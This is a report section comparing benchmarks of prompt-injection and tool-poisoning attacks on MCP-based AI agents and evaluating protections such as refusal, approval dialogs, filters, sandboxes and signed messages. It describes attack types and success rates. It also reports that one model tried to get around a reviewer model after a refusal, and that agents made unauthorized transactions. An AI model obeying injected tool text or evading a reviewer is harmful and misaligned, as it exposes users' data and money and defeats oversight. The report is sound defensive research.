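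## Protections and how well they hold in tests

Researchers need to know how often attacks succeed without a protection before they can judge it. They usually measure this with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Several teams have built benchmarks, which are fixed collections of attacks that they run against different agents. Some have also repeated the attacks with a protection switched on.

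### Benchmarks of models from 2025

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 65 everyday tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails. They collected 304 working tools and altered copies of them to make 405 attack tools. The agents ran real tools, and the researchers then checked the workspace, for instance to see whether a private file had changed. The scores therefore don't depend on the models' accounts of what they did.

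The benchmark has twelve types of attack, of which seven are combinations. These are the success rates for the other five:

| Attack | Average of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool asks for information it does not need | 76.5% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| Tool's response pretends to come from the user | 45.7% | 46.9% | 0.3% |
| Tool returns a false error with an instruction | 39.2% | 65.9% | 1.3% |
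| Instruction in the tool description | 20.2% | 66.9% | 48.9% |
| Instruction in retrieved data | 20.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

The average over all twelve types was 40.35%. The first row raises this average, but in the paper's example the unneeded information is only the name of the language model, which matters much less than a stolen file.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because a model also needs skill with tools to carry out an attack. Attacks succeeded least often against Llama 3.1 8B (19.7%), but it completed only 34% of the users' own tasks while under attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 was highest on both measures, at 60.9% and 86.4%. GPT-5 was an exception, since it completed 84.3% of the tasks but attacks on it succeeded less often than average.

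Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPSecBench*, tested finished products instead: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with its automatic choice of model. They tried 17 types of attack, each 15 times, and grouped them by the part of the system they exploit. (One type applied only to Cursor.)

| Part exploited | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
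| Client | 33.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Protocol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server | 78.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Host | 58.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The researchers recorded explicit refusals separately from attempts that failed for technical reasons. Indirect prompt injection never succeeded on OpenAI's platform, but the model never refused it either, so these failures are not evidence that the model resists the attack.

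*MCPXKIT* gives success rates for 27 of its 31 types of attack, from 30% to 100%, with ten runs each. It does not name the model, which makes the rates hard to use today. It also combines success, risk level, persistence and difficulty into an efficacy score. Secretly adding to a file scores 8.38 and secretly reading one scores 3.85, although both succeeded every time. The scores differ only because the paper treats adding to a file, but not reading one, as having lasting effects. Reading a file could also have lasting effects if it contained access keys.

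### Results for models from 2026

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of MCP agents. It compared nine models, keeping the agent software, tools and tasks the same. The test covered 25 types of attack with five scenarios each, and each model ran every scenario three times, for a total of 3,375 trials across the nine models.

| Model | All 25 types | Indirect injection through a file |
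|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 68.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 74.1% | 93.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.6% | 100% |

The overall average success rate was 64.4%. Two of the 25 attack types succeeded every time with every model because they exploit the client software or the network connection. These two add eight percentage points to every model's total. The figure for each attack type is based on only five scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario three times but set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the runs are close to repeats of each other.

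Developers themselves report much lower attack success rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's automated test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses the test's automated attacker, GPT-Red, in training the models, so the test favors them. On 1,810 attacks from a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, attackers succeeded at least once within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases with GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement is more convincing than the internal score because outsiders devised the attacks.

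The Gray Swan test uses a fixed collection of attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that early fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, but that attackers who adapt to the model may still succeed. The COPEX results suggest that some fixed attacks still work if they are newer or enter by a less familiar route.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

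Benchmarks report very different rates for attacks with similar names:

| Attack | MSB | MCPSecBench | MCPXKIT | COPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 20% | 100% | 90–100% | 27% |
| Shadowing | not tested | 7–53% | 80% | 1% |
| Rug pull | not tested | 73–93% | 80% | 56% |
| Instruction in outside content | 20% | 0–33% | 80% | 53% |
| Interception of messages | not tested | 100% | not tested | 25% |

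Some of the variation comes from the models, but the same attack name can also refer to different events. In MSB, tool poisoning means that an instruction in a tool's description leads the agent to do something harmful, while in COPEX it means that a tool gets past a security check with fabricated results.

Results also depend on the scoring method. Birhan and colleagues scored six types of attack in two ways. Fixed checks of the recorded tool calls and logs gave an average of 76.7%, while a language model that judged the whole record gave 83.3%. A second model judged 1,892 trials and agreed with the first on 84.2% of them. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, found a similar gap, with 19.6% of attacks successful according to a model and 15.4% according to simple rules.

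The number of attempts can change a rate more than either of these. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. By this formula, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's internal test would give an attacker about a 44% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

Real attack attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, ten would succeed at least once in 86% of cases, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Attacks apparently fail every time in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

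None of these percentages is the chance that a particular company will suffer a theft, a point that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes about OpenAI's figures. That chance also depends on how often anyone attacks and what the agent can reach. It is safer to compare results within one benchmark, particularly for the same agent with and without a protection.

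### The NSA's recommendations and the July revision

The NSA's guidance of May 2026 is the main official list of protections. It recommends separating components into zones of trust, checking arguments, confining tools, signing messages, filtering outputs, keeping logs, tracking known flaws and scanning networks for forgotten servers. These recommendations come from security practice, and the agency does not report how much any of them reduces successful attacks on MCP agents.

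The guidance describes the 2025-11-25 version of the protocol. Most of it still applies, but the July revision has changed the setting of several points:

| Point in the guidance | Situation since the July revision |
|---|---|
| Protect sessions against theft | The protocol has no sessions, so the server must check who is calling on every request |
| Servers can query clients and start actions | A server can ask for input only in response to a client's request |
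| Record actions across sessions | Logs need another way to link requests, such as the user's identity |
| Add expiry times and replay protection to messages | The specification recommends an expiry time for `requestState`, but ordinary messages still lack one |
| Treat MCP-aware proxies as immature | Headers now make routing easier, but detecting harmful text still requires reading the body |

### Refusal by the model

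A model that recognizes an injected instruction can refuse to follow it. This protects the user even if the host and server have no other safeguards, and it needs no extra software. In COPEX, only the model changed between agents, so the difference between models shows how much this protection can achieve.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Desktop refused every direct prompt injection, OpenAI's platform refused 73.3% and Cursor refused none. But none of the three refused a poisoned tool or a tool with a copied name. Models have been trained extensively on requests that sound suspicious, and a call to a familiar-looking tool doesn't sound suspicious.

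Refusal also cannot stop attacks that leave the model's input unchanged. Birhan and colleagues describe the input at each step, *c*ₜ, as the standing instructions *h*, the user's task *p*, the available tool descriptions *S*ₜ and the responses so far *R*≤ₜ. The model chooses its next action from this input alone. If an attacker redirects the network connection or exploits a flaw in the client, the input stays the same, so a better model would not prevent the attack.

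Asking a model to reflect before each action is easy but gave little protection. In COPEX, it lowered the average success rate of six types of attack from 85.0% to 81.7%. The reduction was consistent over four repetitions only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Approval, pinning and separation in the host

The host can require a person's approval before a tool runs. This can stop an unwanted payment or message, whatever led the model to request it, as long as the person understands the request. The WhatsApp demonstration showed how an approval dialog can hide the important part of a request.

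Hosts also have to decide which actions need approval. In *MCPXKIT*'s experiments, the agent asked before it deleted a file or ran a command, but it read, copied and created files without asking. A poisoned description could therefore lead the agent to back up and rewrite a configuration file without approval. More approval requests would close this gap, but they would interrupt ordinary work and encourage people to approve without reading.

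OpenAI measured a related protection in simulated workplaces, with tasks that had unclear instructions and complicated permissions. The agent received a policy on when to stop and ask the user. These are the shares of trials with a harmful outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
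| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal but the newer one, GPT-6 Astra, only slightly, probably because it was already more careful. The tasks tested for carelessness more than for resistance to outside attackers. The policy is also only an instruction to the model, so a successful injection could make the model skip asking for confirmation. A confirmation required by the host's code does not have this weakness.

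OpenAI's coding agent Codex can have a second model review risky commands and block those it considers unsafe. This spares the user many questions, but the first model may try to get around the reviewer after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of test runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

With pinning, the host stores the approved text of a tool description and asks for approval again if the text changes. This would stop the rug pulls that succeeded in 73% to 93% of attempts in *MCPSecBench*, provided the change is in the text. It would not help against a description that was harmful from the start, or against new behavior behind the same description. It would also lead to frequent approval requests, since legitimate servers change often too. None of the four MCP benchmarks tested pinning, so the argument for it is based only on how it works.

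The host can also keep servers apart. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that an agent with public weather tools cannot also reach health records. This stops text from one server from leading the model to misuse another. It does not help when one server handles both strangers' text and private data, as GitHub's does. It also prevents some tasks people want an agent to do, such as comparing a private calendar with public flight times. The benchmarks did not measure this protection either.

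### Filtering and logging at a gateway

A filter can inspect requests, tool descriptions and responses on their way to the model. A company can install one at a gateway to cover many agents at once. Filters have more test results than any other protection, although the researchers built them into test agents instead of running them on a company's traffic.

Birhan and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to scan the user's request, the tool descriptions and the responses. On eight types of attack, scanning lowered the average success rate over four models from 80.6% to 41.2%. The average hides a sharp split:

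| Attack | Without scanning | With scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Description that does not match the tool | 85% | 0% |
| Tools that change after the connection starts | 85% | 0% |
| Server with a copied name | 90% | 20% |
| Disclosure of the agent's list of tools | 95% | 40% |
| Tool with a copied name | 60% | 40% |
| Description that causes unnecessary calls | 75% | 70% |
| Description that alters the user's values | 55% | 60% |
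| Redirected network connection | 100% | 100% |

The researchers attribute the remaining failures to parts of the system that the scanner cannot inspect. This explains the last row but not the two above it, because both of those attacks put harmful text in tool descriptions, which the scanner inspected and usually let through.

The score also counts a blocked request as a failed attack, so a scanner that rejected every request would do very well. The scanner checked each response only after the tool had run, so any payment or deletion had already happened.

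Yang and colleagues tested two other filters. MCIP is a classifier trained to spot risky exchanges between agents and tools, and Firewalled-Agentic-Networks (FAN) is a firewall design for networks of agents. They ran both against eleven types of attack. Averaging their results gives these success rates:

| Platform | No filter | MCIP | FAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 53% | 31% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 66% | 54% | 33% |
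| Cursor | 72% | 72% | 48% |

These averages show less protection than the paper's, which count attacks that a filter does not cover as failed attacks. For example, the paper reports that MCIP lowered the average success rate of attacks on Cursor's host from 81.7% to 26.7%. MCIP cannot address two of the four host attacks in that average, and both succeeded every time without it.

MCIP also raised the cost of a round of tests from $0.41 to $0.76 on Claude Desktop and from $0.11 to $0.46 on Cursor, while FAN added little to the cost.

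Zhang and colleagues found that MCIP also made agents complete fewer tasks. On average, the share of tasks completed fell from 56.50% to 48.91%, while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 40.35% to 28.69%. Their combined score, the share of completed tasks multiplied by the share of failed attacks, rose only from 33.70% to 34.88%. For GPT-5 it fell from 52.99% to 46.73%, because MCIP stopped few additional attacks and blocked a good deal of legitimate work.

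This score treats failed tasks and successful attacks as interchangeable. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks but fails to resist 40% of attacks scores 54%, the same as one that completes 54% of its tasks and resists every attack, though a bank would have good reason to prefer the second.

The NSA advises caution with MCP-aware proxies because few exist and they are still maturing, and these results support that advice. It also recommends a simpler proxy that lets agents contact only listed addresses. This proxy could block the theft of data even if every filter missed the injection, but it could not stop data sent through a permitted service, as in the WhatsApp and GitHub demonstrations.

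Logs help investigators find out which tool ran, with which values and for whom, but they don't stop attacks by themselves. The agency recommends recording these details for every call, along with a hash of the result where possible, and sending the records to the company's existing monitoring systems. However, a full record of every value is itself a collection of private data that needs protection.

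### Input checks, sandboxes and narrow rights at the server

A server can stop database injections and similar attacks by checking the arguments it receives, no matter who supplied them. The NSA wants servers to check size, range and context as well as form. In its example, a mathematics tool receives a valid calculation, but another argument causes it to read or write files. Adding these checks mainly takes developers' time, since someone has to decide what is acceptable for each tool.

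Benchmarks provide little evidence about these checks because they use servers with deliberate flaws. In *MCPSecBench*, attacks on a vulnerable server succeeded in 33.3% of attempts on Claude Desktop and 26.7% on Cursor, and the FAN filter reduced both rates to zero. The flaw remained in the server, so a caller without the filter could still exploit it.

A sandbox limits the damage if an attacker takes control of a tool. The NSA recommends using the operating system's mechanisms, such as AppArmor on Linux or AppContainers on Windows, and blocking access to files and internal networks that a server does not need. Setting this up takes work, and rules that are too strict will break the tool. A sandbox also does not stop a server that attacks only by supplying text.

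Yang and colleagues' attack on a sandbox succeeded every time on OpenAI's platform and Cursor but never on Claude Desktop. It failed there because the model refused, so the result is not evidence of a stronger sandbox.

Narrow access rights protect against both attacks and accidents, because a server cannot reveal records that its account cannot read. In COPEX, attacks in which a server returned more data than the task required succeeded in 92.6% of trials. This supports limiting rights at the source, since few models can be relied on to refuse information that a tool has already given them.

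The NSA also advises companies to prefer maintained projects, since the MCP project has archived many popular servers, and to process private data on a local server where possible. Regular network scans can find servers that someone installed for a test and forgot. Such a scan might have led the owner of the exposed customer database to take it offline, though the scan would not have made any tool safer.

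### Signatures and expiry times

MCP relies on connection encryption to protect its messages. This protects a message on each connection along its route, but a gateway that decrypts the message to inspect it could also change it. The NSA recommends attaching a signature and an expiry time to the message itself.

A signature lets the receiver detect whether a message was changed in transit, and an expiry time limits how long a stolen copy is useful. Neither makes the content safe, because a hostile server can sign a poisoned description and an honest client will sign a request that an injected instruction caused. The companies involved also have to distribute and replace signing keys, keep their clocks roughly synchronized, and agree on a format, because MCP does not define one.

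None of the four benchmarks tested signed messages. In *MCPSecBench*, every attempt to intercept unprotected messages succeeded, but the researchers created the conditions for interception themselves. A properly encrypted connection to a server with a verified certificate should stop most outsiders even if messages are unsigned. Signing is most useful where messages pass through intermediaries that the sender and recipient do not fully trust.

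Other proposals call for signing tools instead of messages. Yang and colleagues describe ETDI, a 2025 design that adds OAuth-based identities and access rules to tool definitions. It is meant to stop rug pulls and copied tool names, but clients and servers would have to support it.

### A formal definition of secure MCP

Yang and colleagues also tried to define what a secure MCP system would be. They model it as ℳ = ⟨𝒞, 𝒫, 𝒮, 𝒟, ℱ⟩, where the letters stand for the clients, the protocol, the servers, the data exchanged and the order of the steps. A secure system has to meet four conditions, and any violation counts as a potential attack:

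| Part | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Process(*p*) ⇒ Secure(*p*) ∧ ValidTools(*p*) | The client acts on a prompt only if it is not an injection and the resulting tool calls suit the user's intent |
| Protocol | Received(*m*) ⇒ Sent(*m*) | Every message that arrives came unaltered from an authenticated sender |
| Server | Execute(*t*) ∧ Yields(*t*, *r*) ⇒ Verified(*t*) ∧ ¬Violates(*p*, *t*, *r*) | Only trusted, signed tools run, and their responses break no safety rule |
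| Host | (Effect(*op*) ≠ ∅ ⇒ Authorized(*op*)) ∧ ValidConf(*C*) | Every operation with side effects has permission, and the configuration is sound |

The researchers used the conditions to choose attacks for the benchmark systematically. The conditions also cover some accidents. For example, if a query about otters goes to the web server instead of the company archive, it violates the client condition because the call does not match the user's intent.

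The model does not provide a procedure for computing Secure(*p*), which is the hardest part of implementing it in software. A program that could do so reliably would already have solved prompt injection. The protocol condition also does not rule out replay attacks. If someone captures a valid payment request and sends it again, both copies match a message that an authenticated client sent. To exclude this, the condition would have to require that the server accept each message at most once.

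### Who should enforce security

The specification states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Critics accept that a protocol is only a set of rules for messages, but think MCP's rules and standard software could require much more.

There is a good case for the project's position. A server receives the same `tools/call` message whether the user read the request carefully, approved it without reading it or never saw it. Adding a field to record the user's consent would not help, because a careless host could fill it in automatically. Services also need different safeguards. A rule strict enough for a hospital's records would burden thousands of harmless tools, such as a public weather service.

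Binding rules do not ensure compliance either. Since March 2025, the specification has required servers to check the origin of web requests in order to prevent the redirection attack that succeeded every time in *MCPSecBench* and COPEX. The more likely cause of that result is a server that skips the check, although Yang and colleagues present it as a gap in the specification itself.

The critics' strongest argument is that MCP leaves security to individual developers. The NSA describes MCP's security as dependent on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Every developer then has to discover the same dangers, and many public servers lack authentication as a result. A safer default in an official SDK reaches developers who never read security guidance. OX Security made the same argument about the function that starts local servers. Developers who need the riskier behavior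 can still turn it on.

They can also point out that the specification already contains many rules it cannot enforce. For example, it requires servers to reject tokens meant for someone else, though nothing in the message format makes them do it. The rule is still useful because a tester can send such a token and check whether the server rejects it. The specification's inability to enforce a requirement is therefore a weak reason for leaving it optional.

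The NSA tells companies to add their own controls now, but also calls for clearer specifications and better validation tools. This seems right for behavior that another program can test from outside, such as rejecting a malformed value or an expired token. For such behavior, a mandatory rule, a check in the SDK and a conformance test that sends bad messages would take most developers very little work.

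User consent is harder to test because test messages can't show what a person saw on the screen. The project could make consent mandatory, but nobody is currently responsible for checking whether hosts comply. Someone would have to examine each host, much as researchers did when they compared seven clients, and repeat the work after major updates.
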